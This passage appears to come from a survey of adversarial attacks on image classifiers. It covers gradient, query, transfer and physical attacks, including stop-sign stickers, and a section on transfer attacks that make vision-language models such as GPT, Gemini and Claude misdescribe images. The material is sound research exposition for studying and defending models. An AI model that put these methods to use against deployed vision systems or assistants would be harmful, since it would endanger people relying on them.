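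ImageNet has 1,000 classes, some of them nearly identical, and an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted version that pushes the image toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. It subtracts the gradient of the loss for that class instead of adding the gradient for the correct class. This version made the network misclassify most images even when the perturbations were fairly small.

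Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses nearly the same update as the basic iterative method. The main difference, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, is that PGD starts from a random point within the budget, so it can run several times on the same image and keep the best result. After each step, it projects the image back, replacing it with the closest image inside the budget. For an L∞ budget, this is the same as clipping. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 during training and 20 steps for their hardest test.

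The extra steps lowered accuracy even on a network trained to resist PGD. It classified 56.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under the one-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20.

### Why repeated steps work better

One step would be enough if the slopes of the loss stayed the same up to the edge of the perturbation budget. On a curved loss they change, so a direction that raises the loss at the original image may lower it a little further on.

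Suppose an attacker may change two pixel values, by a and b, up to 0.1 in either direction, and that the loss rises by

a + 0.2b − 10ab

At the original image a and b are both zero, and the slopes are 1 for a and 0.2 for b. Both slopes are positive, so a single large step raises a and b to 0.1, and the loss rises by only 0.1 + 0.02 − 0.1 = 0.02. An attacker who instead takes steps of 0.025 recomputes the slopes after the first step. The slope for b is now 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the attacker starts lowering b while still raising a. After six steps a is 0.1 and b is −0.1, and the loss has risen by 0.18, nine times as much within the same budget.

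Real networks behave similarly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found many linear regions between an image and an adversarial example, so slopes measured at the original image can be a poor guide to what happens further along. Mądry and colleagues found that at small perturbation budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for one step to do about as well as PGD. At larger budgets, PGD's perturbations correlated less with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed partly against it.

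A curved loss might also have many separate peaks, and an attack that climbs the nearest could miss a much higher one. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. They acknowledge that isolated higher peaks may exist, and restarts still helped in their MNIST tests, where one run of 100 steps left their adversarially trained network with 91.8% accuracy and the best of 20 runs left it with 89.3%.

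### The nearest boundary

The attacks so far use a budget that the researcher has fixed in advance. DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, estimates the smallest perturbation that changes the label of a particular image. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the shortest path to the boundary where the score f(x) = w·x + b is zero:

r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖₂²)·w

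In the hand-worked example the score is 0.2 and ‖w‖₂² is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, so r is about (−0.029, 0.014, −0.043). Its length is 0.053, compared with 0.087 for the sign step with ε = 0.05. The input with the largest weight changes the most. The perturbation only reaches the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies it by 1.02 to cross it, which gives a score of −0.004 in this example.

A deep network has curved boundaries and usually more than two classes. In each round, DeepFool treats every class score as linear around the current image and estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the difference in scores by the length of the difference in gradients. It moves the image to the closest estimated boundary and repeats the calculation if the label has not changed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough. Each round requires a gradient for every class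 considered, so it takes more computation than one attack step.

On GoogLeNet, a CNN trained on ImageNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's Euclidean length, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per image, and the fast gradient sign method took 0.08. On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations were about as small as those from the 2013 optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues, but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image instead of more than 50.

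The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sign method. It measures Euclidean length, although the sign method is designed for an L∞ budget. It also uses the same ε for every image, chosen so that the network misclassifies 90% of them, while DeepFool can stop earlier on easy images. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured L∞ size on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a version of DeepFool adapted to that norm, the sign method's perturbations were only about two to three times as large. DeepFool does not guarantee the smallest perturbation, because it relies on a series of linear approximations.

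### A few pixels

Papernot and colleagues looked for an attack that changes few pixels but can change each one by any amount. In the hand-worked example, lowering only the third input from 0.2 to 0.13 reduces the score to −0.01 and changes the class. Choosing which input to change is easy for a linear classifier, because the weights show which one has the most effect, but in a deep network the attack has to recalculate those effects after every change.

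It starts by computing the slope of every class score with respect to every pixel. For a 28 by 28 MNIST image and ten classes this means 7,840 slopes. It then gives each pixel i a saliency value for the target class t:

S(i) = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

where Fⱼ is the network's output for class j. The value is high if brightening the pixel raises the target's score and lowers the others. If brightening it would lower the target's score, or raise the sum of the others, S(i) is zero.

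Very few pixels meet both conditions alone, so in practice the attack scores pixels in pairs. Papernot and colleagues give the example of one pixel with a slope of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes together, and another with slopes of −0.5 and −6. Each pixel fails one condition, but their summed slopes of 4.5 and −5.9 meet both. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes all the slopes and repeats until the network gives the target label or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

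On LeNet, an early CNN for handwritten digits, the attack produced the chosen wrong label in 97.10% of cases and took less than a second per image. It changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 pixels, two at a time over 16 rounds. Larger images are much harder to attack this way because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs, while a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 36 billion if each colour value counts separately.

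### Optimising distortion and a margin

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the slow, full optimisation of 2013. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ)

where δ is the perturbation, c sets the weight of the second term, and

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Zᵢ is the network's score for class i before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The function f measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score of any other class. If the target t is "cat", with a score of 4, and the highest other score is 6, for "dog", then f is 2. With κ = 0, f stops falling at zero, when the score for "cat" matches the highest other score, and the optimiser then only shrinks the perturbation. A larger κ requires the network to score the wrong class, "cat", clearly above every other class.

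The choice of f was the main improvement. Carlini and Wagner tried seven functions on 1,000 MNIST cases. With randomly chosen targets, cross-entropy always succeeded but needed about 25% more distortion than the margin between raw scores. Three functions based on the softmax probabilities succeeded in only 44% to 55% of cases when combined with the substitution described next. The probability of the target class is almost flat near the original image, so c must be very large to move the image at all. The probability rises steeply closer to the boundary, where the same large c makes f outweigh the term that keeps the perturbation small. The raw scores change at a much steadier rate.

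Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner wrote the adversarial image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in that range for any w, and optimised w instead of clipping pixel values after every step. They then rounded each value to one of the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image. Rounding undid some of the attacks because the perturbations were so small. In those cases, they searched further by changing one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again.

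Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack uses a constant, c, to balance causing a misclassification against keeping the change to the image small. To find a good c, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps each, or 200,000 steps per image. Most of this was a precaution, since 1,000 steps came within 5% of the best result 92% of the time. The attack and its L0 and L∞ versions found adversarial examples for every image on undefended networks. In one extreme case on ImageNet, they could cause misclassifications by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. The attacks also broke defensive distillation, the defence they were built to test.

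An attack that can fool a network with much smaller perturbations than another does not always do much better when both are held to the same perturbation limit. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with two different losses. The network's accuracy fell to 46.8% after 30 steps with the margin loss, and to 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy.

### One perturbation for most images

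All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one fixed pattern v could change a network's answer on most images. They required two things of it:

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ and P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here k(x) is the label the network gives to image x, ξ limits the size of the pattern, and δ is the share of images on which it may fail. They built v from a sample of images as follows:

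1. They started with v = 0 and added the current v to the first image.
2. If the label did not change, they used DeepFool to find the smallest extra perturbation that would change it, and added this to v.
3. They projected v back inside the size limit and went on to the next image.
4. They repeated the pass over the sample until v changed the labels of enough images.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" reports a test in which patterns computed from 10,000 ImageNet images were added to 50,000 others. The fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changed, was between 77.8% and 93.7% for six CNNs under an L∞ limit of 10 brightness levels, and between 82.0% and 90.3% under an L2 limit of 2,000. Both limits are about 4% of the norm of a typical image, which is about 250 in L∞ and 50,000 in L2.

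The fooling ratio differs from one minus robust accuracy because it compares the network's label after the attack with its label before it. It therefore also counts images that the network had already misclassified.

The pattern worked on images that were not used to construct it, so it cannot have been fitted only to its sample. A pattern built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of the labels on GoogLeNet. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, reports about 50% for 2,000 images. Most of the changed labels fell into a few dominant classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesise that these classes occupy large regions of the image space, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points.

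Blocking one pattern still leaves the network vulnerable to others. Processing the sample in a different order produced patterns that looked alike but were numerically almost unrelated. Five extra rounds of training on images with such patterns added reduced one network's fooling ratio against a newly computed pattern from 93.7% to 76.2%.

An attacker computes a universal perturbation in advance, then adds it to each new image without computing another gradient or accessing the network again.

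### Detection and segmentation

A classifier gives an image one label, but a segmentation network labels every pixel and an object detector labels many proposed regions, so an attack on either has to cause thousands of errors at once. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017), by Xie and colleagues, describes an attack that treats each pixel or region as a separate target and assigns it a random wrong label. The attack adds up the targets' losses and uses one gradient to change the whole image. Each step includes only the targets that the network still labels correctly, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017). The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the limits as 200 steps for segmentation and 150 for detection. The calculation is otherwise very close to an iterative attack on a classifier, but Akhtar and Mian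 caution that not all findings about classifiers carry over to these tasks.

### Cost and success rates

The table compares the attacks on classifiers in the settings used in the original papers.

| Method | Knowledge needed | Goal | Norm | Attack steps per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | Architecture and weights | Untargeted; targeted version exists | L∞ | 1 |
| Basic iterative method | Architecture and weights | Untargeted; targeted version exists | L∞ | 10 for ε = 8, 20 for ε = 16 |
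| PGD | Architecture and weights | Either | L∞ or L2 | 7 to 100 per run, up to 20 runs |
| DeepFool | Architecture and weights | Untargeted | L2; others possible | Usually under 3 rounds, with a gradient for each class |
| Saliency-map attack | Architecture and weights | Targeted | L0 | About 16 rounds on MNIST, with slopes for all 10 classes |
| Carlini and Wagner | Architecture and weights | Targeted | L2, L0 or L∞ | Up to 200,000 for L2 |
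| Universal perturbation | Architecture, weights and sample images | Untargeted | L2 or L∞ | None for a new image, once the pattern exists |

The original success rates are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers measured them on different networks, with different perturbation budgets and definitions of success, so 97.10% for the saliency-map attack and 93.7% for a universal perturbation do not show which attack is stronger. The networks were also small or old by current standards, but newer CNNs are no safer without a defence. Undefended networks still fall to near 0% robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues found with a CNN in 2026.

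An attacker who wants to change a few images has enough computing power to use any method in the table against such a network. The amount of computation matters much more in adversarial training. One pass over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes 350,000 attack steps with 7-step PGD and would take 10 billion with the full search by Carlini and Wagner.

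## Laboratory attacks without the network's weights

A black-box attacker cannot back-propagate an error through the target network, so white-box attacks such as PGD do not work on it directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes adversarial examples on another network, called a substitute model, and sends them to the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target one altered image after another and uses each output to choose the next change. Most researchers who test these attacks run the target on their own computers but do not let the attack use its weights. They can measure how many queries an attack needs, but not whether the owner of a real service would notice it.

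### Training a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a substitute without a large set of labelled images, by having the target do the labelling:

1. They collected a small set of images, for instance ten of each digit.
2. They sent these to the target and recorded the label it returned for each.
3. They trained a substitute on the labelled images.
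4. They made a new image from each old one by moving every pixel value up or down by 0.1, following the sign of the slope of the substitute's output for the recorded label.
5. They added the new images to the set and went back to step 2.

Step 4 places the new images where the substitute's output changes fastest, so their labels help locate the target's class boundaries. Substitutes trained on images made with random noise failed to learn. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

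Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They uploaded MNIST digits to each service, which trained a classifier automatically, and then used only the labels the classifier returned. They attacked with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3. Two of the substitute models used logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities.

| Service | Accuracy on clean digits | Substitute | Adversarial examples misclassified |
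|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 94.97% | CNN, starting from 150 digits | 84.24% |
| Amazon | 92.17% | Logistic regression, 800 queries | 96.19% |
| Google | 92% | Logistic regression, 800 queries | 88.94% |

The substitute did not have to be accurate. The one used against MetaMind classified only 81.20% of clean digits correctly. Another, which started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, classified 67.00% correctly. Yet MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made using this second substitute.

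These figures come from three digit classifiers that Papernot and colleagues had ordered for the test, not from the companies' own image-recognition products. Amazon's classifier was a logistic regression, not a CNN, and the researchers could not find out what kind of model Google used. When they attacked a traffic-sign CNN on their own machine, also at ε = 0.3, it misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the adversarial examples.

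### Attacking several networks at once

An attacker can also use one of the many freely downloadable trained networks as a substitute. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested this with five ImageNet CNNs and 100 images that all five classified correctly. Untargeted examples made on one network transferred well to the others, which classified only 5% to 39% of them correctly. Targeted examples hardly transferred, with at most 4% producing the chosen label on a second network.

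Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image which misleads several networks is more likely to mislead another one. They therefore attacked a weighted average of the networks' outputs:

minimise −log(α₁J₁(x′) + … + αₖJₖ(x′))

Here Jᵢ(x′) is the probability that network i assigns to the target class, and the weights α add up to one. They made examples on four networks and tested them on the fifth. The fifth network now assigned the target class to 11% to 46% of the images, depending on which network was held out. The rates were highest for the three versions of ResNet, each of which was attacked using the other two among its four substitutes. The rate was lowest for GoogLeNet, which had no closely related network among its substitutes. When the examples were untargeted, the fifth network classified at most 6% of them correctly.

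The perturbations were large. The targeted ones made on four networks changed images by a root-mean-square of about 30 brightness steps out of 255, several times what a limit of 8/255 allows. Examples with a change below 2 steps misled the network they were made on but did not transfer well to other networks.

Liu and colleagues also sent their targeted examples to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. The service returned labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the images made using one network and 76% of those made using four. It returned labels close to the attacker's target for 2% and 18%, respectively. The researchers judged by eye which labels counted as related.

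### Why adversarial examples transfer

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the dataset. According to *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021), networks trained on similar data share adversarial examples even when their structures are very different. Such networks learn to separate the same groups of images, so their boundaries often lie in similar places, and a change to an image that crosses one boundary may cross the other.

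Papernot and colleagues compared the loss gradients of substitute and target networks on MNIST. The gradients' signs agreed more often than chance would explain, especially for pixels in the middle of the image, where the digit is. Adversarial examples made with substitutes that agreed less with the target also transferred less well. The substitute's architecture had some effect too. At a perturbation size of ε = 0.4, substitutes with convolutional layers had transfer rates of 61% to 76% against a CNN, compared with 43% to 54% for those without.

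On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to each other, which seems to contradict the MNIST result. The networks' decision boundaries still lined up when Liu and colleagues moved away from one photograph of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction. In this plane, all five networks classified the image correctly within regions of similar shape, and all five regions were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. A perturbation can therefore transfer without following the second network's gradient, as long as it goes far enough to leave that network's region too. This fits the large perturbations in their experiments, although one plane through one photograph is weak evidence for a general rule.

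### Transfer to vision-language models

Recent work on transfer has moved to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words. Attackers cannot see the weights of commercial models, but they can download image encoders such as CLIP and use them as substitutes. They usually try to make the model describe a different image that they have chosen, rather than aiming for a wrong class. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows a case in which versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude all described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog.

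Making a model give a chosen wrong answer is harder than making it give any wrong answer. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) used three CLIP encoders as substitutes and made Claude 3.5 describe the image wrongly in 67% of cases, but give the intended description in only 26%. Newer models have also resisted the same attack better. In *DarkLLM* (2026), the targeted success rate of an earlier method, M-Attack, was 66% on GPT-4.1 and 34% on GPT-5-mini, and 53% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% on Gemini 3 Flash. The GPT comparison is uneven because GPT-5-mini is a small model, but *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) compared the small versions of both generations and also found the GPT-5 series more robust.

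Attacks have improved as well. The method in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) had an average success rate of 66.7% against GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with about 45% for the next-best method. The tests used 1,000 image pairs per model. On GPT-5.6 Luna the success rate rose from 25.0% to 55.7%, so a low success rate for one attack is weak evidence that a model will resist the next.

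*ADVEDM* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much secrecy hinders an attacker. The success of its two methods fell by about 20% and 30% when the targets changed from models the attacker partly knew to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. The models themselves also differed, so secrecy may not account for the whole drop.

### Two queries for every pixel value

A query attack avoids the uncertainty of transfer by measuring the target itself. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate a slope by changing one input value slightly in both directions and comparing the results. This is zeroth-order optimisation, so called because it uses only the values of a function and not its derivatives. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated the slope for input value i as

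gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

where f is the attacker's loss, h a small number, and eᵢ a vector with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. For the earlier two-input network, with score s = 3x₁ − x₂ and inputs (0.5, 0.2), let h be 0.01. Raising x₁ to 0.51 gives a score of 1.33 and lowering it to 0.49 gives 1.27. The difference of 0.06, divided by 0.02, is 3, which is exactly the hidden weight.

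Estimating the slope for each input value takes two queries. A full gradient therefore takes 6,144 queries for a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, and 536,406 for a 299 by 299 colour image, which has 268,203. An attacker with the weights can compute the whole gradient in one attack step. Ten steps of PGD with estimated gradients would take more than 61,000 queries on the small image and over five million on the large one.

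Chen and colleagues' attack, ZOO, reduces computation by estimating slopes for only 128 values at a time, rather than the full gradient, and updating only those values. For large images, it searches for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit. If that fails, it tries finer perturbations and concentrates on the parts of the image where earlier changes were largest.

On CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded on every image in the untargeted test and in 96.8% of targeted attacks, with perturbations only slightly larger than those of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. Attacks through a substitute succeeded in at most 76.1% of untargeted cases and 11.48% of targeted ones. Chen and colleagues also ran the substitute attack on MNIST, where it succeeded in at most 40.6% of untargeted cases. That is less than half the rate against MetaMind's classifier, so success through a substitute evidently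 depends a lot on the target.

Against Inception v3, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet images within a limit of 1,500 rounds. Each round used 256 queries, so an attack on one image took up to 384,000 queries and about 20 minutes. A difficult targeted attack, which made the network classify a bagel as a "grand piano", first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries. Chen and colleagues set h, the size of each test change, to 0.0001. This is much smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so a service outside the laboratory that accepts only such files would round the change away.

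### Random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack that uses random search instead of estimating gradients. The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting their colour values by +ε or −ε at random. It then picks a random square, sets each colour channel inside it to the original value plus or minus ε, and queries the target. It keeps the change if the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival shrinks, and otherwise discards it. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Each attempt takes one query, whatever the size of the image.

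Square changes suit convolutional networks because a change affects a filter's output most when it covers the filter's whole patch. If the filter is 3 by 3 and the attacker may change 36 pixels, a 6 by 6 square covers 16 complete filter positions, a 3 by 12 strip covers 10, and a single row covers none. In tests on ResNet-50, attacks with square changes needed 73 queries on average, while attacks that changed the same number of scattered pixels needed 339.

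Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. It failed on 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and on none for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Successful attacks took an average of 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. The median on VGG-16 was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

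Part of the saving in queries over ZOO comes from allowing larger perturbations. Shifting every value of a 299 by 299 image by 0.05 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean (L2) length of about 26, while ZOO's perturbations on Inception v3 averaged 1.2. With the L2 length limited to 5, the L2 version of the Square Attack failed on 7.1% of images for Inception v3 and needed 1,100 queries on average, still a very small fraction of ZOO's query limit.

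Attacks that use the network's weights are not always stronger than those that do not. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the Square Attack reduced accuracy to 92.58%, slightly below the 93.33% that the best white-box attack had reached. It used up to 20,000 queries and 50 restarts per image. The standard test AutoAttack includes the Square Attack for this reason, as a check that does not depend on gradients.

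### When the target returns only a label

Many services return a label without probabilities, so a small change to the image usually produces no visible change in the answer. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes the Boundary Attack, which needs only the label. It starts from an image that the target already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original. In each round, it tries a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the label is still wrong, it tries a small step closer, and keeps that step if the label remains wrong. The attack adjusts the length of its sideways steps so that about half of them leave the image misclassified.

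The attack starts from an adversarial example, so its results are best judged by how small the perturbation becomes. On a CIFAR-10 network, the median squared perturbation was about 3% smaller than DeepFool's and 25% smaller than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack. On VGG-19, it was half the size of Carlini and Wagner's but one and a half times DeepFool's. Brendel and colleagues thus used labels alone to come close to the results of good white-box attacks, but every trial step, including the rejected ones, required a query.

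*Back in Black* (2021) describes how HopSkipJump adds noise to an image until its label changes, then uses binary search to find the decision boundary, repeatedly halving the interval between a correctly classified image and a misclassified one. At the boundary, even a tiny change can alter the label, so the attack tries many small random changes and uses the ones that produce the wrong label to estimate the direction of the misclassified region. It then moves in that direction and searches for the boundary again. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) report that it needed significantly fewer queries than several earlier label-only attacks.

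### One pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, limited the attacker to changing one pixel, which could take any colour. They searched by differential evolution, which improves a population of candidates over many generations. Akhtar and Mian explain that each of the 400 candidates consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The method makes a new candidate by adding the scaled difference between two existing candidates to a third. The new candidate replaces an existing one if it does better, which in an untargeted attack means that the network assigns a lower probability to the correct class.

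The attack could move 68.36% of test images from the Kaggle version of CIFAR-10, and 16.04% of ImageNet test images, to at least one wrong class. The CIFAR-10 figure depends heavily on the version of the data. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives success rates of 63.53% to 71.66% for three networks on the Kaggle version, but 22.60% to 35.20% on the original.

The one-pixel attack tests 400 candidates in each generation, which takes 400 queries, more than the Square Attack averages for a whole image. However, it tests for a different weakness. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) points out that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist a one-pixel attack, and vice versa.

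### Query limits and monitoring

A network whose weights are hidden still has adversarial examples, because they depend on how it classifies images, which an attacker can observe from outside. Hiding the weights does make them harder to find, and it can expose attackers who rely on queries. A query attack sends the target hundreds or thousands of nearly identical images, a pattern that the owner of a service could look for. The owner can also charge for queries or limit their number. A limit of 1,000 per image would stop ZOO before it had estimated one full gradient on a CIFAR-10 image, but most Square Attacks at the larger budget would finish well within it. Withholding probabilities would block both and leave the attacker with label-only methods.

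Papernot and colleagues expected such limits and cut their queries over ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600 by extending only a random selection of images after the third round. They also warned that several users could split the queries among their accounts, making the attack hard to detect. Once the substitute exists, the attacker can use it on any number of images without further queries.

An attacker who downloads a substitute network can make an adversarial example without querying the target. Query limits and monitoring for repeated images therefore do not protect against this kind of transfer attack. The defender has to rely on such attacks succeeding less often, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer.

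## Tests on printed objects and on systems in use

A physical test measures whether a perturbation still misleads the network after the changes introduced by printing, lighting, distance and the camera. A successful test shows that the attack works under the conditions the researchers tried. It is weaker evidence about other conditions because most studies use only a few objects, since printing and filming them is slow.

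### Photographs of printed images

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial ImageNet images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a mobile phone and gave the photographs to Inception v3, the network they had used to compute the perturbations. QR codes in the corners of each sheet let a program straighten the photograph and crop the images to their original size. They pointed the camera roughly straight at the page under normal indoor lighting, and did not design the attack to account for the printer or the camera.

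They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of working adversarial examples that the network classifies correctly again after they are printed and photographed. The table gives their results at a budget of 16/255, with 102 randomly chosen images per method.

| Method | Accuracy on digital adversarial images | Accuracy on photographs of them | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
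| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The attack that was most effective on digital images was least effective once they were printed and photographed. Iterative attacks make subtler perturbations, which this process destroys more easily. Small perturbation limits also made attacks less likely to survive, and at 2/255 even the one-step attack had a destruction rate of 61.1%.

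A real attacker could choose which image to print, so Kurakin and colleagues repeated the test with images that the network misclassified with at least 80% confidence in digital form. The destruction rate fell to 5.1% for the one-step attack but rose to 60.0% and 87.5% for the two iterative attacks. The researchers suspect that iterative attacks reach high confidence through exact combinations of pixel values that a photograph does not preserve.

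"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" concludes that an attacker using the one-step method with a perturbation limit of 16/255 could expect the network to misclassify about two thirds of the photographs of printed adversarial images. But the network also misclassified about a fifth of the photographs of clean images, so the attack itself accounts for a little over 40 percentage points. In separate digital tests, changing the brightness and contrast did little to protect the network, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterative attacks.

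Kurakin and colleagues also tested printed images on a demonstration phone app, which mislabelled a washing machine. They describe this as a black-box attack because they had not computed the perturbations on the app's own network. Akhtar and Mian note that the app used Google's Inception model, so the attack probably transferred between similar networks. The filmed demonstration used only a few images, too few to establish a success rate for phone apps in general.

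Later attacks accounted for the printer and camera. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), the attack computes its loss from the network's output on the photographed image. It then back-propagates as if printing and photographing had left the image unchanged, a shortcut called a straight-through estimator. With perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, this reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero in many cases, although the same images worked poorly as attacks in digital form. Faint perturbations can therefore survive printing and photographing if the attack is optimized for both. The test used six images, one phone and 113 photographs. The paper identifies distortion from printing as the main obstacle.

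### Averaging over viewpoints

A printed page seen from straight ahead is an easy case. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted objects that a network would misclassify from any side. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the perturbation that works best on average over many simulated views:

maximise E[ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ·‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

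Here x is the original, x′ the adversarial version, and t a random transformation such as a rotation, a change in lighting or added camera noise. E is the average over these transformations. The first term increases with the probability the network gives the target class. The second penalises visible differences, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match what people perceive. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

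Averaging over distances can change which pattern an attack produces. Suppose one pattern gives the target class a probability of 0.99 at one metre but 0.01 at two and three metres, and another gives it 0.6 at all three distances. An attack computed for one metre would yield the first pattern. The average log-probability is −3.07 for the first and −0.51 for the second, so expectation over transformation yields the second.

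The attack cannot average over every possible view, so it samples some at each step. For solid objects, x is the texture, the coloured surface of a three-dimensional model. A program renders the model in 40 poses, with varying camera positions and backgrounds. Each pixel in a rendering is a weighted sum of texture colours plus a constant, so the attack can back-propagate the loss through the rendering to the texture. It then changes the texture slightly, renders new poses and repeats.

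In simulation, the method worked in an average of 96.4% of random views across 1,000 flat images, each with a randomly chosen target class. Across 200 combinations of a solid object and a target class, the average was 83.4%, and the rate was much lower for some combinations.

Athalye and colleagues then had two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, made on a commercial colour 3D printer. Its colours were noticeably inaccurate, so they included random colour errors among the transformations. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs, as another wrong class in 16% and as a turtle in 2%. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59%, as another wrong class in 31% and correctly in 10%. It classified ordinary prints of both objects correctly every time.

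The turtle showed that changing the viewpoint does not always defeat an attack, but the setting was fairly narrow. The attacker had the network's weights, and the simulated camera distance varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units. Athalye and colleagues give no guarantee for views outside the chosen range. They also found that a wider range generally requires a larger perturbation, and some of their objects had visibly altered surfaces.

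### Stickers on a stop sign

A road sign requires a much wider range of distances than a turtle on a table, and an attacker cannot repaint the trees behind it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) for this case. It solves

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ]

where δ is the perturbation, f the network, L the loss and y* the label the attacker wants.

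M is a mask, a grid of ones where the attacker may change the sign and zeros everywhere else. To position it, Eykholt and colleagues first let the attack change the whole sign, with a penalty on the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) to concentrate the perturbation in a few places. They then placed the mask over those places, shaped it to look like graffiti, and computed the perturbation again with an L2 penalty.

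The non-printability score (NPS) keeps the perturbation to colours a printer can produce. For each colour in the perturbation, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, then adds up the results. If a printer could make only black (0) and white (1), a mid-grey of 0.5 would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a dark grey of 0.1 would score 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and black would score zero.

The last term averages over viewing conditions, as in Athalye and colleagues' method, but the images xᵢ include real photographs of signs taken at different distances, angles and light levels. Eykholt and colleagues argue that simulated transformations alone may miss physical effects. They also added artificial crops and brightness changes to the photographs. The function Tᵢ moves the perturbation to match each image, so that it rotates with the sign.

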